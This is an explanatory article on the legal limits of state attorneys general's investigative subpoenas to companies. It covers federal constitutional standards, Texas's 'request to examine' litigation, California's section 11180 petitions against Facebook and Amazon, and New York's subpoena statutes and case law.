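# State attorney-general investigative subpoenas against technology firms and their legal limits

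## How an investigative subpoena works

An investigative subpoena is a demand for documents, written answers or sworn testimony that a government official sends before filing any lawsuit. In the United States, many come from state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. Legislatures have given them this power so that they can find out whether a company has broken state law. Many state statutes call the demand a civil investigative demand, or CID, when the matter is civil. Facebook, Amazon, Airbnb, Google and Twitter have all received investigative subpoenas, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, received some in 2026. A company that receives one need not be a suspect, as it may simply hold records about somebody else.

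In most states the voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the office sets its own priorities. It defends the state in court and brings cases under statutes on consumer fraud, antitrust and charities. The company under investigation usually holds the evidence for those cases. A customer can report that a product did not work as advertised, but only the company's files show what its managers knew when they approved the advertisement. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Robert Jackson described investigative power as a way to get information "from those who best can give it", who also have the most reason to withhold it. Investigating first can also help the company, because an attorney general who finds nothing can close the file without publicly accusing anyone.

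An investigative subpoena differs from discovery, the process in which the two sides of a lawsuit demand documents from each other. Discovery starts after one side files a complaint describing the dispute, and the complaint limits what each side may request. An investigative subpoena is issued without a complaint, so a judge can assess it only against the subject of the investigation, and the company gets no documents in return.

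An investigative subpoena is less intrusive than a search warrant. The company's own staff collect the records, and a judge usually gets involved only if the company objects or refuses. A warrant lets officers enter the premises and take things away, so a judge must first find probable cause, meaning sworn facts that make it likely the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

An investigative subpoena most closely resembles a grand jury subpoena. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. Jackson wrote that it can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or because it wants assurance that nobody is violating it, and he used it as his model for what an investigating agency may do. The main difference is that a grand jury investigation can lead to an indictment, while an attorney general's civil investigation can lead to a settlement,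 a suit for money or an injunction, or no action.

### From service to contempt

An attorney general's power to issue an investigative subpoena comes from statute. California's attorney general relies mainly on section 11180 of the Government Code, and New York's on several statutes. The subpoena normally cites the statute, describes the investigation in a sentence or two, lists what the recipient must produce and sets a date for producing it.

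The deadline to respond runs from service, the formal delivery of the demand. From then on, the recipient must also preserve whatever the demand covers. Its lawyers typically tell employees to keep their messages and engineers to switch off automatic deletion. A company that destroys records after it knows of an investigation risks court sanctions and, in a serious case, an obstruction charge.

Lawyers for the company and the attorney general then negotiate whose email the company will search, how far back it must go, which requests come first and who may see the results. The company produces documents in batches, withholds what it considers privileged, and may object to some requests while it answers others. Many demands never go beyond this stage or reach a judge.

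Most disputes over these demands begin with negotiations to narrow them. One that went further involved a Virginia civil investigative demand to the AJP Educational Foundation, a nonprofit that operates as American Muslims for Palestine. Defence lawyers who handle such demands described the case in the legal news service Law360 (2026). The Virginia attorney general was investigating possible violations of the state's charitable fundraising law and wanted information about the group's activities, finances and donors. The group complied in part, then petitioned a state court in Richmond to modify the demand or set it aside, objecting mainly to disclosing donor information. The judge denied the petition and eventually held the group in contempt for not complying. The Virginia Court of Appeals also denied it relief in December 2025. Meanwhile, a federal judge had suspended the contempt order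 and blocked the demand to the extent that it sought information protected by the First Amendment. By early 2026 the two sides were discussing how to narrow the requests.

A state attorney general's investigative subpoena is usually non-self-executing, which means the recipient faces no penalty for refusing until a court orders compliance. If the recipient refuses, the attorney general must petition a court to enforce the subpoena. The recipient can then raise its objections before the judge, who may enforce the demand, narrow it or reject it. If the judge orders compliance and the recipient still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it or jail the individuals responsible.

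Some demands carry penalties that can accrue before a court rules on them. In *Morton Salt*, the federal statute imposed a forfeiture of $100 a day on a corporation that kept ignoring an order for a report after notice of its default. The companies warned that the government could delay its suit to avoid judicial review while the penalties grew. Justice Jackson replied that he was "not prepared to say that courts would be powerless" against such a tactic, but he did not decide the question because neither company had tried to get the order clarified or changed.

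### What a recipient can do

A recipient has four options and can combine them. Complying makes sense when the request is small or the company is not the target of the investigation. Negotiating costs little, and the company gives up few objections if its lawyers reserve them in writing. An article by lawyers in Law360 calls negotiated narrowing "often the most effective strategy", and the company can still go to court over any remaining disputes.

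A recipient that goes to court usually files a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. Some states, including Virginia, call it a petition to modify or set aside. The recipient almost always has to file in the attorney general's home state, even when its best argument rests on federal law. The same lawyers consider such a filing "a losing proposition" in most cases. They base this on their own practice and give no count of wins and losses, but the constitutional test that judges apply gives little reason to doubt them.

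The remaining option is to sue the attorney general in federal court, generally under Section 1983, the statute that lets people sue state officials for violating federal constitutional rights. For years, federal courts told recipients who sued early that the dispute was not ripe, because no state court had enforced the subpoena and perhaps none ever would. But if a recipient waited for the state court to rule, that ruling could also settle the federal claim (preclusion), or the federal judge could decline to interfere with a state case already under way (abstention). The U.S. solicitor general called this a "Catch-22". In 2026 the Supreme Court changed part of this in a case about a demand for donors' identities. Ordinary businesses, which have no donors to protect, have more often argued that federal law bars the state's investigation. The Law360 lawyers consider this the main argument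 available to such businesses and say it seldom succeeds.

### The constitutional test

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and companies have long argued that a compulsory demand for their files counts as a search. Justice Wiley Rutledge rejected most of that argument for the Supreme Court in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling, Wage and Hour Administrator* (1946). Newspaper publishers had refused subpoenas from the official who enforced federal wage and hour law. He wanted their records to learn whether the law covered them and, if so, whether they were breaking it. The publishers argued that a court first had to decide whether the law covered them.

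Rutledge thought this put things in the wrong order. An investigator uses a subpoena to find evidence for a charge, so requiring him to prove part of the charge first would stop much investigation "at the threshold of inquiry".

The Court based its answer on probable cause on what had happened to the publishers. No officer had tried to enter their offices or seize their files. They faced only court orders to produce specified records, after a full chance to object, so the rules for warrants applied by analogy at most. The requirement of probable cause is met if a judge finds that the legislature authorized the investigation, that its purpose is lawful and that the documents are relevant. An investigator has to show very little to meet this standard. In one of the two cases, the Court enforced the subpoena even though the investigator had offered little more than general allegations that the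 publisher did business across state lines.

*Morton Salt* went further. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, an appeals court had backed the order, and the companies had filed reports to show their compliance. Some four years later, the Commission demanded new and much more detailed reports, though it had no evidence that any of them had violated the order. Morton Salt and International Salt refused and called the demand a fishing expedition. Jackson was willing to assume that it was one. He reasoned that judges may not conduct such inquiries because the Constitution limits them to deciding actual disputes, but that this limit does not bind an agency responsible for making sure companies obey the law. In his view, even "official curiosity" could justify the request.

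He reduced the constitutional requirements to a sentence that lawyers still argue from. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must be "not too indefinite", and the information must be "reasonably relevant". Each condition is easier to meet than it looks:

- Authority depends on the statute. The attorney general has to be investigating something that the legislature has put within the office's reach, and need not show that the recipient did it.
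- Definiteness covers both clarity and breadth. A recipient must be able to tell what to hand over, and the list must not be excessive for the purpose. Rutledge said that this "cannot be reduced to formula". He relied on a 1911 decision that had upheld a demand for copies of all letters and telegrams that a company's president had signed over two months.
- Relevance means relevance to the investigation. Since the attorney general defines the investigation, a vague description makes more documents relevant.

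The test's main weakness is that a company can spend a great deal of money answering a demand that passes it. Rutledge wrote that officious examination can be so costly that "it eats up men's substance". His safeguard was that a judge can refuse to enforce a demand that goes too far. But in *Morton Salt*, the U.S. Supreme Court expected recipients to ask the agency for reasonable terms before they complained to a court. The salt companies had instead denied that the Commission could demand any such report, so the Court declined to consider whether this demand was excessive. A company that wants a judge to narrow a subpoena is therefore better off documenting what it offered and what full compliance would cost than flatly refusing.

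Both decisions concerned federal agencies. The Fourth Amendment also binds the states through the Fourteenth, so the decisions set the minimum standard that a state attorney general must meet. State law can impose stricter requirements.

The Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give evidence that could convict them of a crime, helps a company even less. Rutledge treated it as settled that corporations have no such privilege. An executive who holds the company's records also cannot withhold them because they would incriminate him personally. Part of the reason is that governments that chartered corporations kept a right to inspect their books, known as visitorial power. Jackson added that a corporation owes its existence as an artificial person to the public and so "can claim no equality with individuals" in matters of privacy. This reasoning is a little weaker now that anyone can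 incorporate by filling in a form, but the rule has survived. An attorney general can therefore subpoena a memo admitting a violation as readily as a price list, unless some other protection such as attorney-client privilege covers it. Individuals keep their own privilege, so an employee whom the attorney general calls to testify may still decline to answer incriminating questions.

### A judge before a penalty

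This leniency toward investigators depends on the recipient being able to reach a judge before being punished for refusing. A Los Angeles law required hotel owners to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and refusal could mean six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck it down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because an owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the request before choosing whether to obey. The Court said an ordinary administrative subpoena would be enough, provided that the owner could move to quash it first.

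Texas also had a tool with no provision for review by a judge. A statute about a century old lets the state's attorney general send a business a "request to examine", and the manager who receives one must "immediately" let the office inspect and copy the company's records. A company that refuses forfeits its right to do business in Texas, and the manager commits a misdemeanor that carries up to 180 days in jail. Judge Stephen Higginson noted the missing provision in *Spirit Aerosystems, Incorporated v. W. Kenneth Paxton* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Texas. He also declined to call the request a subpoena, a word that appears nowhere in that chapter of the Texas code.

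On February 7, 2024, the office of Ken Paxton, the attorney general, brought such a request to Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that runs shelters for migrants in El Paso. According to Annunciation House's *Litigation Updates*, the charity asked for thirty days to respond but was given only one day, which it used to obtain a temporary restraining order. Paxton then accused the charity of smuggling migrants and asked the court to revoke its registration because it had not opened its records immediately. His lawyers argued that even the one day had been "a matter of grace". In July 2024 the trial judge declared the request void.

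Seven weeks after the visit to El Paso, Paxton's office sent a request to the parent company of Spirit AeroSystems, a Kansas manufacturer that makes the fuselages for Boeing's 737 and has one facility in Texas. The office asked about manufacturing and inspections, as well as diversity initiatives and pay. Spirit sued in federal court. Magistrate Judge Mark Lane found the statute unconstitutional and said the decision "wasn't that hard", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Texas' 100-Plus Year Investigatory Tool Ruled Unconstitutional* (2024). The district judge agreed and barred Paxton from enforcing any request against the company.

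On appeal, Paxton's lawyers defended the statute by arguing that his office almost always gives recipients weeks to comply. Higginson answered that the statute didn't require the extra time, so Paxton could stop allowing it whenever he liked. The lawyers also argued that every recipient eventually gets a judge, because the state has to go to court before it can take away a company's registration. Higginson replied that this review comes too late, because a recipient who loses the penalty case is penalised without getting a chance to comply after hearing the judge's view. Few businesses would risk their existence on winning, so most would hand over records even if the state had no right to see them. Paxton's lawyers defended this pressure as a way to make recipients put "skin in the game", but Higginson found nothing in the Fourth Amendment that lets a state demand that.

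By then, however, the Texas Supreme Court had resolved the problem with the statute through interpretation. On May 30, 2025, it held in the Annunciation House case that nobody could reasonably read "immediately" literally. A recipient may use the state's procedural rule on subpoenas to seek a protective order before the deadline, and the state cannot impose penalties until that review is complete. A Texas request now works much like an investigative subpoena elsewhere. Higginson wrote that the lower court had been right on the law as it stood when it ruled. But on June 26, 2025, the appeals court vacated the injunction and sent the case back, as both sides had asked. It did not decide whether Paxton's requests to Spirit were reasonable.

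For Annunciation House, the same ruling was mostly a defeat. The Texas Tribune reported that the justices unanimously found that the trial judge had erred in permanently blocking the records requests. According to State Court Report's *Paxton v. Annunciation House*, they also allowed Paxton to pursue his suit to close the charity for allegedly harbouring migrants illegally, but left the trial court to decide whether the allegation was true. Paxton dropped the suit on November 9, 2026. Ramirez (2026) reported in *After nearly 3 years, AG Ken Paxton drops fight to shut down* that he did so "with prejudice", which bars the office from suing the charity again on similar allegations. Paxton had lost a race for the U.S. Senate six days earlier and was due to leave office in January. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, had said he would review Paxton's cases.

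## California: section 11180 and the petitions against Facebook and Amazon

In California, as in most states, a company that ignores an investigative subpoena from the attorney general faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply. This gives recipients limited protection, because the judge requires very little before issuing that order and recipients cannot bring the dispute to a state court themselves.

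The attorney general's investigative power comes from sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code, which are not specific to technology or consumer protection. They apply to the head of every state department, including the attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice. Under the California Government Code's *Investigations And Hearings* (2007), a department head may investigate business activities and subjects "under the jurisdiction of the department", along with violations of any law or rule of the department. A Sacramento judge described the law the same way in 2025.

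The attorney general can investigate many subjects because the office enforces both the state's antitrust law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Violating another statute can also count as unfair competition, so an investigation into Covid precautions at Amazon's warehouses could end in a judgment under the Unfair Competition Law.

During an investigation, section 11181 lets the office inspect and copy records, subpoena witnesses, documents and physical objects, and send interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient must answer in writing. The attorney general can delegate these powers to a deputy. Investigators often don't know which manager or engineer has the answer they want, so section 11184 lets them describe their topics "with reasonable particularity". The company must then find the people who know most about each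 topic and send them to testify.

Section 11185 limits how far witnesses must travel. Individuals only have to testify in their home county or less than 75 miles from where they live. A company with a California office testifies in the county of its main office in the state or within 150 miles of it. If a company does business in California but has no office there, the subpoena can set the testimony within 75 miles of the company's own premises. Anyone who lives or does business in California may have to deliver documents to a county where the attorney general has an office. If a recipient neither lives nor does business in California, a court sets the place, and the attorney general can use the civil litigation procedure for witnesses outside the state.

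If a recipient refuses, the attorney general petitions the superior court, California's trial court. The petition must state that the recipient had proper notice of when and where to respond, that the office served the demand in the prescribed manner, and that the recipient failed to respond. The court then issues an order to show cause, which requires the recipient to appear and explain its refusal. If the judge finds that the attorney general "regularly issued" the subpoena, section 11188 requires the judge to order the recipient to testify or produce the records. The recipient must also answer any interrogatories "without objection". Disobeying that order is contempt.

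Section 11187(d) is unusual because a recipient that objects must state its objection, but a court can rule on it only in a proceeding that the department head brings. In Virginia, a company can itself ask a judge to set the demand aside. California's rule may suit a company in no hurry, since no fine builds up while it waits. It also lets the attorney general choose when the dispute goes to court and, usually, when the public hears about it.

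### What "regularly issued" means

The leading case arose from a 1960 investigation by the office of Stanley Mosk, then attorney general, into whether the concrete block industry had broken the Cartwright Act, California's antitrust law, or the state's Unfair Practices Act. A deputy subpoenaed about fifteen months of documents from Rocklite Products, a maker and distributor of the blocks. Rocklite did not comply, and it did not respond to the order to show cause or the order to produce the documents. The judge held the company in contempt, fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the records.

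Rocklite and the officers took the matter to the California Supreme Court. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), Chief Justice Phil Gibson rejected nearly all their arguments about the attorney general's power. The statute then required the petition to be filed in the county where a "hearing" was pending, and no hearing was pending against Rocklite. Gibson read the word to include an investigation, because departments depend on investigations that never lead to a hearing. The Legislature has since added "or investigation" to the text. The officers also pointed out that the antitrust statutes had their own rules for obtaining evidence. Gibson replied that those rules governed lawsuits already under way and did not limit the attorney general's power to investigate beforehand.

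On the constitutional question, Gibson adopted *Morton Salt*'s comparison of an agency's investigative power to a grand jury's, so California's attorney general can demand records without first filing a charge. He also adopted the three federal conditions: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the records must be relevant to the inquiry. He left open whether the ban on unreasonable searches covered such a demand.

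Rocklite still won, because it had not been properly served. Mosk's staff had handed the subpoena and the order to show cause to the company's sales manager, and had left the final order with the manager of one of its three offices. The rules for serving a summons on a corporation required the papers to state that the person was receiving them on the company's behalf, and these papers did not. The trial court therefore had no jurisdiction over Rocklite, so its order was invalid and nobody could be in contempt of it. The officers stayed out of jail, but nothing in the opinion prevented Mosk from serving the same subpoena again correctly. Sections 11184 and 11188 now expressly require service in the manner of a summons.

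*Fielder v. Berkeley Properties Co.* (1972), a state Court of Appeal decision, explained what a judge has to find before enforcing a subpoena. A subpoena is "regularly issued" if it follows the Government Code's provisions on what the department may investigate, what it may do in an investigation, and how it must serve the papers. The judge does not assess whether the investigation is wise or likely to find anything. *Fielder* described the hearing as "confined to determining whether the subpoena conforms to legal and constitutional standards", but it also said recipients must get a ruling on all their claimed constitutional and legal rights before they have to obey. A company can therefore argue that a demand is too broad, that it reaches privileged material or that the court has no jurisdiction, but it cannot defeat the subpoena by arguing that it is innocent.

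These arguments came up in a recent case, after Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the Plastics Industry Association, a trade group based outside the state. Bonta was investigating whether the petrochemical industry had misled Californians into thinking that recycling would solve plastic pollution. The subpoena was modest for such an investigation, covering three series of old newsletters and reports and any papers that had ever been at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware.

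The association objected that Bonta had not specified the violation he was investigating. Judge Richard Sueyoshi of the Sacramento County Superior Court quoted the grand jury passage from *Brovelli* in *ORDER re* (2025) and found the petition's short description of the investigation sufficient. He also found that California had jurisdiction over the association, mainly because it employed a full-time lobbyist in Sacramento who promoted its position on recycling to legislators and the public.

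The association's best argument was that producing the papers would expose its members and internal debates, in breach of the First Amendment. The argument failed largely for lack of evidence. Sueyoshi had excluded one of the chief executive's two declarations and much of the other, in part because they contained hearsay or lacked foundation. Bonta's lawyers could counter the remaining evidence with the newsletter's first issue, which stated that it was "not confidential" and urged readers to share it with newspaper editors. The association had also given the requested documents to the Hagley library in 1988. A subpoena recipient with information that was actually secret, and a properly sworn account of who had kept it secret, might do better before the same judge.

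Sueyoshi enforced the subpoena in full, but the process was slow. Bonta's office served the subpoena in August 2022, petitioned in May 2024 and got its order in February 2025, with production due in late April. The office was seeking a set of old newsletters, some of which were already online. They were due about 32 months after it served the subpoena, and it took 21 of those months to petition.

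### Facebook: the executives' email

California began investigating Facebook in June 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The British political consultancy had obtained data on as many as 87 million users, by Facebook's count, through a personality quiz app. Fewer than 300,000 people had downloaded the app, but it could also read their friends' data. Xavier Becerra, Bonta's predecessor, was investigating whether Facebook had deceived its users about who could see their information.

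Becerra complained that Facebook took more than a year to respond to his first request for documents. On June 17, 2019, his office served a second subpoena with a set of interrogatories. According to Courthouse News, it asked for communications among executives about:

- whether to audit the access that outside developers had to user data;
- the third parties that had received expanded access;
- the relationship between a company's advertising spending and its access to data;
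- major news stories about privacy, and the introduction of new privacy features.

The office also wanted transcripts of testimony that current and former employees had given in a lawsuit by Six4Three, a defunct photo-sharing app. Six4Three claimed that Facebook had cut off the app's access to data to suppress a potential competitor while telling the public it was protecting privacy.

These requests concerned what senior people at Facebook knew. The company's privacy settings were public, but whether it had misled anyone depended partly on what its managers said to each other about developers' access. Becerra said that Facebook had not searched the email of Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, or Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer. According to his press release, which appears in KMJ's *California AG Becerrra Taking Legal Action Against Facebook*, Facebook had left 19 of 27 interrogatories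 unanswered, partly answered six, and produced no documents for six of the document requests.

Facebook replied that it had cooperated extensively and provided thousands of pages of written responses and hundreds of thousands of documents. The two sides could both have been right, since Facebook was describing everything it had supplied since the investigation began, while Becerra was objecting to gaps in its response to the second subpoena. Even so many documents would be of little use to an investigator if they left out the two people whose decisions mattered most.

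Becerra filed his petition in San Francisco on November 6, 2019, less than five months after serving the subpoena. The filing made the investigation public. Later that month, Facebook signed an agreement to respond to some of the requests by November 26 and hand over more documents in December and January, according to Reuters' *Facebook agrees to provide additional documents in California AG data privacy probe*. The two sides set a hearing for February 19, 2020, on the requests still in dispute.

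The state obtained the rest through negotiation. *Facebook hit with additional subpoena in California privacy probe* (Swift, 2020) reported that Facebook produced thousands of documents that year, made witnesses available and responded to the outstanding interrogatories. In February, Becerra's office had served a third subpoena, which became public only through a court filing that summer. On August 18, 2020, Judge Ethan Schulman dismissed the petition at both sides' request "without prejudice", which left the attorney general free to petition again.

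The dispute lasted fourteen months from subpoena to dismissal, nine of them in court. Becerra got records and witnesses that Facebook had refused him, but the outcome set no precedent on executives' email. Schulman wrote in the order that Facebook had finished its good-faith efforts to produce what the parties had "agreed upon during negotiations", which may well be less than Becerra had subpoenaed. Swift did not report whether the agreed searches included Zuckerberg's and Sandberg's mailboxes.

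The investigation outlasted the petition by more than five years. On March 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge entered a judgment that requires Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $50 million in civil penalties and to police outside developers' access to user data more closely. Meta admitted no liability. PPC Land's *California court signs 50m Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* traced the case to the circumstances behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The documents from the 2019 dispute probably helped the state build its case, though this is a guess based on the shared subject, since PPC Land's detailed account does not mention the subpoenas. The nine months of litigation over the subpoena were a small part of the nearly eight years between the start of the investigation and the penalty.

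### Amazon: infections in the warehouses

Becerra's second large petition against a technology company concerned workplace safety. In 2020, as the pandemic spread, his office spent months asking Amazon informally how it was protecting its California workers. On August 19, it issued subpoenas for details of Amazon's precautions, including its sick leave policies and cleaning procedures, and for raw data on infections and deaths at its facilities in the state. The data mattered most because only Amazon had the full count, and investigators could not tell how well the company's policies were working without it.

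Becerra went to court in Sacramento less than four months later. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Becerra Petitions Court to Compel Amazon to Comply* (2020), accused the company of missing several further chances to comply and said that "time is of the essence". It gave no count of unanswered questions like the one in the Facebook case, so it is harder to judge how much Amazon had held back. Becerra's office also said that it had reached no conclusion about Amazon's precautions. NDTV reported Amazon's reply that it was "puzzled by the Attorney General's sudden rush to court".

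Amazon had some reason to be surprised. Bonta later waited almost two years for the plastics association's newsletters. But the newsletters were decades old, while workers in a warehouse with an outbreak needed to know about it that week. An attorney general who may have to wait months for a court order has good reason to file early when the harm is ongoing.

The dispute ended on November 15, 2021, eleven months after the petition and fifteen after the subpoenas, when Bonta announced an agreed judgment in a new lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law. The lawsuit rested on a Labor Code provision that requires employers to notify workers of Covid cases at their worksites. According to the California Attorney General's *In Nationwide First, Attorney General Bonta Secures Judgment Requiring Amazon to Comply* (2021), Amazon had to tell its warehouse workers the exact number of new cases within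 a day and report cases to local health agencies within 48 hours. It also had to pay $500,000 towards enforcing consumer protection laws. Amazon denied the allegations.

Bonta's announcement did not mention the petition, but the settlement left the petition with little purpose. In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Stipulated Final Judgment* (2021), the attorney general gave up any civil claim over Amazon's Covid-related health and safety practices in its California facilities up to that date. The document also cites records that Amazon had already given the office, identifying them by serial numbers that go above 15,000. Lawyers usually number the pages they produce in sequence, so Amazon had probably handed over at least 15,000 pages by then.

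The subpoenas covered sick leave, cleaning, infections and deaths, but the judgment's requirements mostly concern notices. For a year, Amazon also had to send the office reports every sixty days, including a spreadsheet of its case notifications at ten facilities that the attorney general picked. The judgment preserved the office's powers under section 11180, so the attorney general could subpoena Amazon again to check compliance or to investigate something else.

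Neither petition appears to have produced a ruling on how much the attorney general could demand. Each dispute ended when the company agreed to terms the office could accept, so future subpoena recipients have no decision to cite about executives' email or infection data. In both disputes, though, the attorney general went to court within five months.

### Local prosecutors and the privacy agency

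In California, a company that resolves a dispute with the attorney general may still receive a subpoena from a local official. Section 16759 of the California Business and Professions Code gives every county's district attorney the same investigative powers as the attorney general for suspected violations of the antitrust, unfair practices and unfair competition laws. For unfair competition alone, it also gives them to the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, in practice Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose, and to the lawyers for the counties that contain those cities. The city attorney of San Francisco, which is both a city and a county, has them too.

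Unlike the attorney general, these local officials must "reasonably believe" that there may have been a violation, so they cannot investigate merely for assurance that everyone is obeying the law. Recipients of a city attorney's or county counsel's subpoena must first serve their objections and try to settle them with the official. If that fails, they can ask the superior court to quash or modify the subpoena without waiting for the official to act. Section 11187(d) denies this remedy to recipients of the attorney general's subpoenas, and section 16759 does not give it to recipients of a district attorney's.

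The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, also issues investigative subpoenas. In August 2025 it went to court to enforce one for the first time, against Tractor Supply, a national chain of rural supply stores. The agency was investigating, among other things, whether the company had ignored customers who opted out of the sale and sharing of their personal information online.

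According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Fortune 500 Company Faces Subpoena Enforcement Action*, the subpoena required answers under oath, and Tractor Supply refused to answer questions about its practices during certain periods. This refusal was narrower than Facebook's, but it can still seriously hamper an investigation, because if the agency cannot learn when a practice began, it cannot tell how many customers were affected. As with Facebook, the public learned of the investigation through the petition. The agency had never before disclosed an ongoing investigation.

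## New York: the attorney general's subpoena powers and the Airbnb case

In New York, a company can challenge an attorney general's subpoena in court without waiting for the office to sue, as it would have to in California. The attorney general then has to show some factual basis for the investigation. Airbnb, the online marketplace for short-term rentals, used such a challenge to get a subpoena thrown out in May 2014, but eight days later it agreed to hand over data. The New York office also has advantages, since it can choose among several statutes, some of which make it a crime to refuse a subpoena without good reason.

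### The statutes

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law has the widest everyday use. It lets the attorney general sue a business over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts". Under the text reproduced in Justia's *General Duties* (2025), fraud includes any deception, misrepresentation or concealment, and conduct is repeated if it affects more than one person, so one misleading statement to two customers can be enough. According to Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, the section dates from 1956 and was obscure until Attorney General Letitia James used it to sue Donald Trump. They add that the office has recently used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies.

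The section does not specify which laws a business must break for it to apply. In the Airbnb case, the office relied on it to investigate violations of housing and tax law. Each new duty the legislature places on businesses, presumably including the RAISE Act's duties for AI developers, gives the office another kind of violation to investigate.

The attorney general can "take proof" and issue subpoenas to prepare a suit under section 63(12), and the text does not limit the subpoenas to the business under suspicion. An earlier version allowed subpoenas only in connection with a "proposed application" to a court. According to a memorandum on the court records site Trellis, the sponsors of a 1980s bill wanted to remove that limit and give consumer protection investigators the same freedom as antitrust and securities investigators. The current text no longer includes the word "proposed" and also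 allows the office to keep issuing subpoenas after it has sued.

Section 349 of the General Business Law, which covers consumer protection, also gives the attorney general subpoena power. For decades it prohibited only deceptive practices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on December 19, 2025, the first update to the state's consumer protection law in 45 years, according to WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026). Since February 17, 2026, section 349 has also prohibited unfair and abusive practices. DLA Piper's *New York enacts the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the new prohibitions. Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception.

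The definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025):

- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.
- A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of people who do not understand the risks, cannot protect their own interests or reasonably rely on the company to act for them.

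These definitions should make more of a company's files relevant. In an investigation into deception, the attorney general compares what a company told its customers with what it knew. An investigation into unfairness can start from the injury, so the attorney general can ask for accident records, internal estimates of harm and the cost of preventing it, even if the company never misled anyone. The act also removed what Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) called a "consumer-oriented" limit on the attorney general's cases, so the injured party could be another business. The amended section applies to companies outside New York that do business there, and to companies in New York for what they do elsewhere. A company still has a complete defence if its practice is subject to federal rules, such as those of the Federal Trade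 Commission, and complies with them.

The office relies on section 343 of the General Business Law for antitrust cases and on section 352, part of the Martin Act, for securities and commodities fraud. Under either section, the attorney general can investigate in response to a complaint or because an investigation seems to be in the public interest. The office can question witnesses under oath, demand books and papers, and require a company to provide a sworn written statement of "all the facts and circumstances". The Martin Act was one basis for the office's subpoena to the oil company Exxon over what it had told investors about climate change.

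These two sections carry stronger penalties than the consumer protection statutes. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 352* makes it a misdemeanor to disobey a Martin Act subpoena without reasonable cause. The antitrust section has a similar rule, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in jail, or both, according to the New York State Senate's *Investigation by the attorney general*. A witness who tells an outsider what came up in the inquiry without the attorney general's permission also commits a misdemeanor. The office needs a court order to serve an antitrust subpoena outside New York, but it can get one without notifying the recipient by showing that the information bears a reasonable relationship to the investigation.

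Section 63(8) of the Executive Law is broader still, but the attorney general needs the governor's approval to use it. It allows inquiries into "matters concerning the public peace, public safety and public justice" and does not require a suspected violation. Disobeying a subpoena issued under it without reasonable cause is also a misdemeanor.

### Quashing and enforcing

New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) governs objections to a subpoena. Section 2304 (New York State Senate, *Motion to quash, fix conditions or modify*, 2014) requires the recipient to first ask the attorney general to withdraw or change the subpoena. If that fails, the recipient can file a motion to quash in the supreme court, the state's trial court, but must do so promptly. The judge can cancel the subpoena, narrow it or attach conditions.

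If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the attorney general can ask the same court to enforce it under section 2308(b), which covers subpoenas that call for a response somewhere other than a court. A judge who finds that the subpoena "was authorized" must order compliance. The New York State Senate's *Disobedience of subpoena* allows up to $50 in costs and a penalty of up to $50, plus any damages that the refusal caused. A judge can also send a sheriff to bring in a witness who fails to appear, and can jail one who appears but refuses without reasonable cause to answer questions or produce papers. The witness stays in jail until he complies or the court releases him, and the court must review the case at least every 90 days.

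According to an opinion on the New York Courts website, a recipient cannot be held in contempt of such a subpoena until a court has ordered compliance. Subpoenas under section 63(12) and section 349 are therefore not self-executing, much like California's. The Martin Act and the antitrust law have harsher terms, but both excuse a recipient who has a good reason for not complying. A pending motion to quash would probably count as a good reason, and it also gives the recipient the pre-penalty review that *Patel* requires.

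### Some basis for investigating

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, explained what an investigator has to show in *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers Moving & Storage Co.* (1973). Bess Myerson, New York City's commissioner of consumer affairs, suspected a moving company of deceiving its customers. In February 1972 her staff went to its offices twice to "audit" the books, and on the second visit the company asked them to leave. In May she subpoenaed nearly all the company's records on its New York City customers since the start of 1971, including contracts, bills, payments and damage claims.

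Myerson justified this by swearing that she had received "numerous complaints". Over 85% of them alleged that the move had cost considerably more than the estimate, sometimes five times as much. She did not state when the complaints had arrived, whether anyone had checked them, or how many there were, so the percentage could have meant six complaints out of seven.

Judge Charles Breitel wrote that an agency has to show its authority, the relevance of what it wants and "some basis for inquisitorial action". The basis can fall well short of probable cause, but complaints from a few disgruntled customers are not enough. The basis required depends on the scope of the demand and the stage of the investigation, so a tentative inquiry needs little but a subpoena for all of a company's books needs more. The court quashed Myerson's subpoena but let her try again with better evidence or a narrower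 request.

This is stricter than the federal minimum in *Morton Salt*, although Breitel denied that the decision freed agencies from showing any basis. He worried about the number of city agencies, which together regulated almost every business and could harass people based on "shadowy complaints and surmises".

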